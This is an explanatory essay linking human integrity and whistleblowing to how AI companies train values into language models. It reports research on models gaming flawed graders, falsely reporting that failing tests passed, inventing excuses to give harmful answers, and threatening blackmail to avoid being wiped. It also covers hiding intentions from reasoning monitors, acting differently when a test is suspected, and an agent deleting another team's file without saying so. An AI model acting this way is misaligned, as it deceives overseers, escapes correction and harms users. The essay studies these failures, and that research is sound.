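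C. Fred Alford spent many hours with whistleblowers, including at a support group, for his book *Whistleblowers* (2001). Many described a "choiceless choice", much as the rescuers did, and some said they could not have lived with themselves. But while Colby and Damon's interviewees were serene, several of these whistleblowers had lost their homes and marriages, and were bitter that their colleagues and the law had protected them so little. If they had acted on a prediction of how they would feel afterwards, they had predicted badly. Alford's sample may overstate how badly whistleblowers fare, however, because those who recovered may have felt no need to attend a support group.

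In January 2004 Joseph Darby, an American soldier in Iraq, gave army investigators a disc of photographs showing fellow soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. He described hesitating for weeks because some of the soldiers were his friends and he feared what they might do to him. He first left the disc in an envelope with an unsigned note, and did not admit it was his until an investigator questioned him. Four months later the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, named him at a televised hearing. People in his home town called him a traitor, and the army moved him and his wife into protective custody.

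Darby's struggle suggests continence by Aristotle's standard, but it might not by Foot's, because loyalty to friends and fear of being killed make honesty harder without showing any wish to see prisoners suffer. He also tried to stay anonymous, which counters a suspicion raised by most famous examples of integrity, that the person acted for recognition.

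## Training a machine to hold values

Companies that make language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to design how their products behave, whereas nobody designed Joseph Darby to report his friends. They want a model to stay honest when nobody is checking its work and when a user gives it clever reasons to lie.

A company usually trains a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. In fine-tuning, the company trains it on examples of how a good assistant replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, people or other programs score its behaviour, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Character training uses these methods to give a model stable values and traits, which the company often sets out in a document called a constitution or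 model specification.

### What a score can teach

Graders can score only what they can see. Suppose a model does 100 tasks, and an honest answer to each scores 1 point. On 90 of the tasks, the graders would catch any cheating and give it 0. On the other 10, they can't detect cheating, and a dishonest answer looks good enough to score 2. A model that never cheats scores 100 points, and a model that cheats only on those 10 tasks scores 110. The scores therefore favour cheating only when it can't be detected over never cheating. If undetected cheating scored the same as honesty, both models would score 100, and the scores would favour neither.

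Steven Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that almost every reward used in reinforcement learning (RL) has this flaw, because it depends only on what a system visibly does. Companies can set traps by giving a model a tempting chance to misbehave and penalising it if it does. Byrnes thinks the model mostly learns from this which chances are traps. He compares the model to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot left the front door open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner would still get on the bus.

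Byrnes argues that training could teach a machine to "follow the rules unless nobody will know", even though "follow the rules" is simpler. Game-playing programs can already learn exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find the highest-scoring strategy. His argument mainly concerns future systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. In 2025, he thought language models still got most of theirs from pretraining, along with some good behaviour that more reinforcement learning could gradually erode.

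Researchers at OpenAI call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it expects a grader to reward. They compare it to a medical program that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of looking for signs of disease. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* describes a similar problem in parenting, where children punished for lying may just learn to lie better. It suggests looking for an AI counterpart to Deci and Ryan's theory of how people come to accept values as their own.

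### Approval reward

Children also get away with misbehaving, yet many grow up not to steal. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls approval reward. You feel good when someone you like is paying attention to you and seems pleased, and bad when she seems unhappy. You then come to feel the same way when you are alone and only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects that this happens thousands of times a day. For example, a person saving for a car may feel proud each time they put money aside, months before they can buy it.

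On this view, the brain rewards thoughts as well as visible acts, so secrecy offers little protection from guilt. A trustee alone with his dead friend's $10,000 only has to picture the friend's face to feel bad about taking it, even though he knows nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where you can be certain that it won't escape and still feel anxious. He contrasts the trustee with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when he notices that it has followed a rule. Byrnes expects that robot to end up wanting its owner to notice it following rules.

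Approval reward is an internal sanction, so Byrnes's theory is partly a sanction account. But he also thinks approval reward shapes which desires people want to have, because these are mostly the ones their friends and heroes would admire. If so, it could explain how people acquire Frankfurt's second-order desires. It could also explain why someone would refuse a pill that removes guilt, since few people admire a man who drugs himself to rob his friend's heirs. But the same drive would make a boy who admires gangsters proud of his loyalty to the gang, so it explains why people keep to their standards better than it explains why those standards are good. The brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce approval reward are also still hypothetical.

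Language models learn to imitate people, so they show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in us. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this behaviour will last as the models become more powerful. He expects a system built mainly by reinforcement learning to have no approval reward unless programmers add it, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

### Human kindness and human virtues

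Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts that training will make machines kind in the way people are. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and raise more children, but a reputation for honesty could have brought many of the same benefits without any kindness. Empathy may also depend on a shortcut in the human brain. If we understand other people with the same mechanisms we use to understand ourselves, imagining their pain can hurt us. A machine that works differently might predict our pain accurately without being hurt by it.

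Soares adds that an AI might stop being kind after reflecting on its values. Suppose it is kind only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera, and it notices that this is inconsistent. Many people would resolve the inconsistency by caring about distant strangers too, but the AI might drop kindness altogether. Soares uses this story, which he doesn't claim is likely, to argue that small differences in how a mind settles its internal conflicts can lead to very different behaviour.

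This is a good argument against expecting kindness to appear in machines by itself, but it is less clear how far it applies to a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about kindness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that the results of alien motives are harder for people to predict. But it treats as somewhat reassuring the fact that current systems often behave well in situations they were not trained on, even if their motives are strange.

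In *Aligning to Virtues*, Richard Ngo asks which values would be worth training into an AI. An AI that wants to bring about the best outcome has a reason to seek power, since power would help it do so. Fixed rules tend to permit too much or too little, and an AI that simply obeys its users could help one of them plan a terrorist attack. Ngo would prefer politicians with integrity, kindness and a sense of duty to politicians who behave in any of these ways, and he suggests the same for AI. An honest person, for example, tries to make sure others understand correctly, while someone who only follows a rule against lying can still mislead them with true statements.

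Ngo admits that virtues give an AI more room for judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether its training has worked. People also agree on the names of virtues more easily than on what those virtues require. Himmler's men, for example, had a sense of duty. Ngo's proposal also doesn't answer Soares, who could accept that an honest and kind AI would be ideal and still doubt that anybody can make one.

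### Good examples and good reasons

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead with the wipe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 out of such behavior, using tests that offered chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

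Researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI, and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the new set it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on the new set cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

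In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) cut misbehaviour to about 1%. Matching that result with examples in which the model itself faced the dilemma took about 85 million tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

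Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers suspect that the original model had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. Claude misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation.

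The drop to 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the most successful instructions also told the model to be open and to leave final decisions to humans. The training may have strengthened those habits as well as the reasoning. This makes the results hard to compare with Hoffman's theory that children develop a conscience when parents explain how they have hurt someone.

Doing well on a few tests can also be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's perfect score on these tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They also don't claim that their methods would stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high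 score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### The same cheese for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from conduct more cleanly by giving two copies of a small model different reasons for the same preferences. After pretraining, they trained one copy on documents that explained the model's taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained it by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

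The two copies behaved the same in training and differently only in new situations. They are like two trustees who both return the money when a lawyer is watching, one because he cares about the heirs and the other because he cares about his reputation. In this case the researchers knew what the difference was because they had created it.

They then applied the method to dilemmas like the one with Kyle. Their documents explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on these documents and examples of simple conversations cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more of those examples, one of the models did about as well without the documents, so the main benefit of the documents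 may be to reduce the number of examples a model needs.

Li and colleagues also compared adding reasons to a set of five rules with adding a similar length of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, such excuses fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the extra rules.

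This is encouraging, because people also find clever excuses for breaking their commitments. However, the documents discussed self-preservation, the temptation in the tests. The models had trained only on simple conversations, so they were applying that guidance in a new setting, but they did not have to work out for themselves that self-preservation could be a bad reason.

### Rewarding good character

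OpenAI has tested whether rewards, the subject of Byrnes's argument, can produce broadly good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier. The model scores well if it withdraws the claim and badly if it invents another source. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model trained for just as long on ordinary data alone.

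The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. When the researchers used only health conversations for the trait training, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness produced no significant gains, so the improvements came from rewarding the traits.

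The trait-trained model also declined less when a prompt told it to play a medical adviser who gives bad advice. Its average score on health tests fell from 0.46 to 0.34, while the comparison model's fell from 0.40 to 0.14. It also resisted later training on harmful medical advice, but in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

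Some of the gains came with more refusals. In everyday conversations, the trait-trained model refused 2.7% of requests, up from 1.5%. But refusing more can't explain most of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered.

These results are evidence against the idea that rewards only teach a model to please graders on the tasks it was trained on. They don't refute Byrnes, because all 53 tests also have graders, and a model that had learned to please graders in general might do well on many of them. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the same difficulty: a model may behave honestly only because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of OpenAI's tests used data from real conversations, which should look less like tests.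 The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, though its average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

### Whether the values are internalised

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave answers more in line with it and blackmailed less, so the researchers concluded that the models had internalised it to some extent. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In a person, such a gap would suggest that they know what is expected of them but have not fully accepted it.

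Psychologists look for signs that people have internalised a standard by studying how they behave when alone. Kelman, for example, varied whether an influential speaker would see students' answers. Researchers can similarly compare how a model behaves when it has signs that somebody will check its work and when it has signs that nobody will, without deciding whether models feel anything. However, a capable model may recognise the second situation as a trap, and Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be good at spotting such traps.

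Other tests are harder to apply to a model. If a model has no feelings, it can't be keeping its word to avoid guilt, so we would learn nothing from the test of a pill for guilt. But ruling out guilt doesn't show that the model cares about the person it made a promise to. A training score also differs from a sanction that somebody expects, because the score has already changed the model, which may get nothing for being honest afterwards. In that case the model is more like people who retaliate against strangers in anonymous experiments out of a habit that past rewards produced.

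Calling a value "internalised" should still mean more than that it generalises. A model that has generalised "avoid upsetting the user" behaves the same way in many new situations, including some where the user needs to hear bad news. Li and colleagues' two copies show that the reason for a value can determine how a model generalises from it. A harder test would be to remove the reason, as with the trustee. A model that had only learned to return money might keep insisting on returning it after the heirs had freely given it up.

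### Values that can be corrected

If a company made its model's values impossible to change, it couldn't correct mistakes it had made in training them. Suppose it trains 100 models, and 95 end up with good values while 5 end up with subtly bad ones that nobody has noticed. All 100 give equally confident moral arguments. If each model resists correction whenever it is confident, the company can't fix the 5 bad ones. If they all accept correction, it can, though it risks sometimes making a good one worse.

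In the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. It worries that a narrow rule could teach a model something unintended about itself. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when that wouldn't benefit the person it is talking to, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person.

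Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, and to put this above its own ethical judgment even when it is confident that it is right. This is because training is imperfect, so Claude might have harmful values without knowing it. Anthropic says this is not "blind obedience", since Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, like a conscientious objector. But Claude should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape to prevent people from stopping it. Anthropic thinks a good person in Claude's position would accept this for now.

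This resembles one of Holton's resolutions, which people make because they expect their judgment to become unreliable. It is a sensible answer to the problem of the 5 bad models, but it depends on the people doing the correcting. Ngo's objection to obedience applies here in a weaker form, since an AI that never resists its overseers offers less protection if the overseers turn bad. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some people have the opposite worry. They think that giving Claude long-term goals of its own makes it more likely to decide that it must subvert human control for the greater good, and that just training models to follow orders would be safer.

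Even a strong wish to be correctable could go wrong. An AI that wanted to be as open to correction as possible over its lifetime might deceive people today to stop them from removing that wish. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* suggests a different kind of value, in which an AI promotes openness only in an open way. The value of an act would be

f(openness of this act) + g(openness expected later),

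where both terms have limits and g has the narrower ones. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. A serious deception would lose 10 now and gain at most 3 later, so no amount of future openness could justify it. The post argues that such a value can grow stronger only if acting on it usually leads to more of the same, much as Aristotle thought people become just by acting justly. It leaves open whether ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a value of this form.

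OpenAI's researchers also reward openness to correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues aim for what they call selective persistence, in which a model resists people who try to make it harmful but still responds to legitimate requests. In their tests, a prompt asking for careful medical advice improved the trait-trained model about as much as the comparison model, so the training hadn't made it resist instructions in general. But following a helpful instruction is much easier than accepting a change to one's values. A model with bad values might also misjudge which changes are harmful and resist those that would correct it. The researchers warn against the "lock-in" of undesirable characters, and found that openness to correction was still a relative weakness of recent models.

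## When training rewards a machine for breaking its values

Developers need to be able to correct a model's values, but they don't want to destroy them by accident. After character training, a model may go through more reinforcement learning, on coding tasks for example, and some of the graders will have flaws. If cheating scores higher than honest work, the model receives an opposing reward, meaning a reward for breaking values it recently learned in earlier training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) set up such rewards on purpose in *It's Just a Small Weapon* to test whether character training would hold.

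### How an opposing reward differs from a bribe

An opposing reward, which a model gets for breaking its values, is the closest machine counterpart to the temptation facing a trustee with a secret deposit. Both would gain by breaking a commitment. A trustee who resists the temptation is much the same person as before, and one who gives in can still regret it. But whenever the model breaks its rule and scores well, training changes the model itself, adjusting the numbers inside it so that it will break the rule more often.

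The model need not want the score, or even know there is one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points, though it had no concept of a reward. Some models reason about what a grader will like, and for them a score may work more like a bribe. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test of whether training makes a model care about what a grader will like. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the test on an open model called Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

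A closer human comparison is the stronger guilt pill, which would make the building inspector stop caring about her tenants. She could refuse that pill, but rewarding a machine for breaking its values is more like slipping her a small dose each time she approves a dangerous building.

Training can reward only what a model does. Suppose a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts it will cheat about 100 times, and the reward can strengthen the habit each time. If it would cheat only once in ten million attempts, there is about a 1% chance that it will cheat at all in the same 100,000 attempts. So training might not change a model that found cheating unthinkable, in something like Frankfurt's sense, but it would change one that was merely very honest.

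Experiments partly support this. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more and more. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, cheating grew about five times more slowly than the rewarded skill, and the researchers never produced high rates of cheating in the training they were able to run.

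A model can also face something more like ordinary temptation within a single task, without any retraining. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly, then looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of story. When a model called Qwen worked on impossible coding tasks, this "going badly" signal rose over the ten turns before Qwen cheated and fell afterwards. On one task Qwen cheated 97% of the time, and subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced this to 39%. Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating, but Qwen then often reported that failing tests had passed.

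In 73% of the runs without cheating, the signal also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so that level is not a breaking point. In another model, the signal was just as high when the model failed honestly. Still, this puts pressure on a model without changing its dispositions, as a bribe does to a person.

### Rewarding a small model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They taught it five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so those two rules were a good measure of how well the training had worked.

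The researchers wrote three versions of the rules and trained a separate copy of the model on each. One version gave no reasons. Another gave the reason that the model's constitution required it to follow the rules. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. In that version, for example, the model should avoid harm because other countries won't use American AI unless they trust it.

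The copies learned the rules from documents about them, examples of answers that followed them, and reinforcement learning in which another model scored how well the copies complied. Afterwards they nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, the second copy cited its constitution and the third cited American interests.

In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded answers to harmful requests written in a particular format and penalised answers to the same requests written in plain words. In a separate test, the original model, which had no character training, had given harmful answers to 8% of the specially formatted requests. After 60 steps of training, it gave them to 82%. The odds of a harmful answer had risen about 52-fold, equivalent to growth of about 7% at every step.

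The character-trained copies had reached 60% by then, so character training had slowed the change. But after 120 steps they gave harmful answers nearly as often as the original model. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate of harmful answers after 120 steps was 65%. Reminding the copies of their constitution did not restore their refusals.

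Even the delay probably had little to do with the rule against harm, because a copy that had learned the other rules but not that one resisted for about as long.

In another experiment, the copies worked on coding tasks where they could score well by exploiting flawed tests. The researchers then gave them tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained copies learned to cheat too. Using about a quarter of the training to reward them for following the constitution did not help. That portion included some questions about not gaming a measure, but good answers in conversation did not carry over to writing code.

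The reasons for the rules made little difference in either experiment. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that explaining the values behind rules reduces excuses for breaking them, but they did not afterwards reward their models for breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues also tested a peculiar reason for avoiding harm, which was mainly to protect the reputation of American AI. A model that avoids harm for this reason resembles the boys in Adeimantus's complaint, whose fathers praised justice for the good name it earns. The experiment leaves open whether a model would hold out longer if it had learned to avoid harm out of concern for the victims.

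Khursheed and colleagues trained only one copy on each version of the constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between the reasons. They also describe the harmful-request training as very contrived, because half of the requests carried the special format and the graders openly rewarded the harm. A company's accidental mistakes should be rarer and less consistent, but a company may also train a model for far more than 120 steps.

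### Excuses

By the end of the harmful-request training, the copies wrote arguments that their rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers. One copy wrote that it was describing "just a small weapon". Another wrote that helping with a crime was acceptable because nobody would be physically hurt. After the same rewards, the original model wrote such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers. It often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

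Other researchers have found the same thing. Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded a model for a behaviour, then put a constitution forbidding that behaviour in its instructions, and the model reasoned its way around the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues also summarise *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect* (2026). In that study, Colognese and Ward gave models characters that approved of cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then rewarded them all for cheating. When models with anti-cheating characters learned to cheat, they made more excuses and more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

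In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most offenders accept society's rules and excuse themselves beforehand, for example by denying that anyone will be hurt. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked for these excuses in seven AI models by asking each whether it would take a shortcut in various dilemmas at work. The models' answers contained about 146 times as many excuses when they chose the shortcut as when they rejected it. But the models chose it in only one of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves, compared with 64 of 700 when told to imagine that they had human impulses such as stress and frustration. They may therefore have been imitating how people make excuses. Ozer and Nti do not claim that the models felt tempted.

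Reinforcement learning explains the excuses in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment more simply than self-deception does. Character training had taught the copies to consider their rules before answering. A copy that decided the rule against harm applied would refuse and score badly, while one that decided it didn't apply would answer and score well. Nobody graded the reasoning, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded answer, so finding exceptions became a habit. The original model made fewer excuses because it consulted rules less often.

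People who deceive themselves usually have something to protect, such as the good opinion of themselves that Batson's coin-flippers wanted to keep, but the model need not have anything like that. Still, part of the process may be similar in people. A clerk who gets money every time he finds a reason to take a bribe gets a lot of practice at finding reasons. Holton advises people to stop reconsidering a resolution once they have made it, which would be hard for a model trained to check its rules at every request.

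Excuses are useful evidence for developers, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could flag repeated attempts to justify breaking its rules. In the coding experiment, however, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained copies' cheating than of the original model's on one of the two sets of impossible tasks. This was apparently because the copies cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

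### What later training leaves alone

More of the character training lasted in behaviour that the researchers had not rewarded. After learning to cheat at coding, the copies still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with flawed grading. After the harmful-request training, the original model lied more, but lying barely increased in the copies. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived too, but the preference for America often faded, even when the later training did not oppose any of the rules. All the models behaved worse after the harmful-request training in tests that tempted them to commit blackmail and similar acts.

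*rl creates split personas* similarly reports that a model that had learned to cheat for reward seemed to behave well when nothing suggested a grader, or when the rewarded act was also the right one. Doris might call this a local trait, like helping strangers only after finding a coin.

Studies that seem to disagree about whether trained values last have often used different kinds of later training. Kutasov and colleagues gave a model documents about Claude's constitution, then used reinforcement learning that supported the same values by rewarding the model for being harmless. The benefits of the documents lasted, and the model kept improving. They don't claim that their methods would work where tasks encourage cheating, and they add that developers need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

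Later training can also have nothing to do with the values. Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested this in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, and another on as many documents about AIs that chose to behave badly. A third model was trained on neither set. All three then had ordinary training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the first model still did best and the second worst. In realistic conversations, the first two models scored about the same. On longer tasks that required the models to act, all three scored about the same.

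The documents in that study described AIs in general and did not teach the model a character of its own, so the result may reflect the documents as much as the later training. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly not to scheme, and Khursheed and colleagues report that the effect weakened only slightly when the model was later trained to improve its abilities.

Later training that opposes the values usually overrides them, at least in the behaviour it targets. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of training on documents like Korbak's. In the most encouraging result, Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model resisted later training on harmful medical advice. It was far more resistant on other topics, but only somewhat more resistant on health questions, which the harmful training was about.

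One idea for limiting the damage is to influence which motive the reward strengthens. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a framework in which rewarding an act strengthens the motive behind it and weakens competing ones. A trustee who returns money to protect his reputation, and is praised for it, will care more about his reputation. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* applies this to flawed graders. It suggests giving a model a harmless wish to score well on its current task, which developers can easily satisfy. If a flawed grader then rewards cheating, the reward should strengthen that wish instead of a worse motive.

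### Punishing the admission

If developers penalise cheating whenever they detect it, they may teach a model to hide it. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, found that a monitor caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they trained models against the monitor, the models learned to hide their intentions. A developer who then counted only openly planned cheating might think the models had become more honest. Khursheed and colleagues followed the paper's advice and left their models' reasoning ungraded.

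Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried another approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor catches a model cheating, their method lets the model learn from the attempt instead of penalising or discarding it. But it confines that learning to a separate set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the researchers delete after training. Deleting them can also remove cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because the model had stored both kinds in the same parameters. So far, they have tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

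### How often current models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this in AI agents. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

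OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These figures reflect the combined effect of everything a company did to a model. A low rate might mean that character training withstood flawed rewards, that the company fixed the flawed rewards first, or that the model has learned to expect graders. Meinke describes a model that sees how it could cheat but does the task properly because a grader would probably catch it, much like the trustee who pays because a lawyer has a copy of the receipt.

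Fable 5.2 may be partly like this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a situation that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a test of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, tested a single situation, and calls the results very tentative.

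A model's answers about cheating are also a poor guide to its behaviour. In another part of their study, Ozer and Nti gave models short coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written instructions. GPT-5.6 cheated on 86% of these tasks, though it had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas. Two Claude models never cheated. The three models that cheated identified the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it to the user only 27% of the time.

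Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests, and no model cheated in 280 further attempts. So much of the earlier cheating seems to have come from uncertainty about whether to follow the instructions or pass the tests. Kant's trustee, by contrast, already knows whose money he holds, and telling him again would not make it easier to give up.
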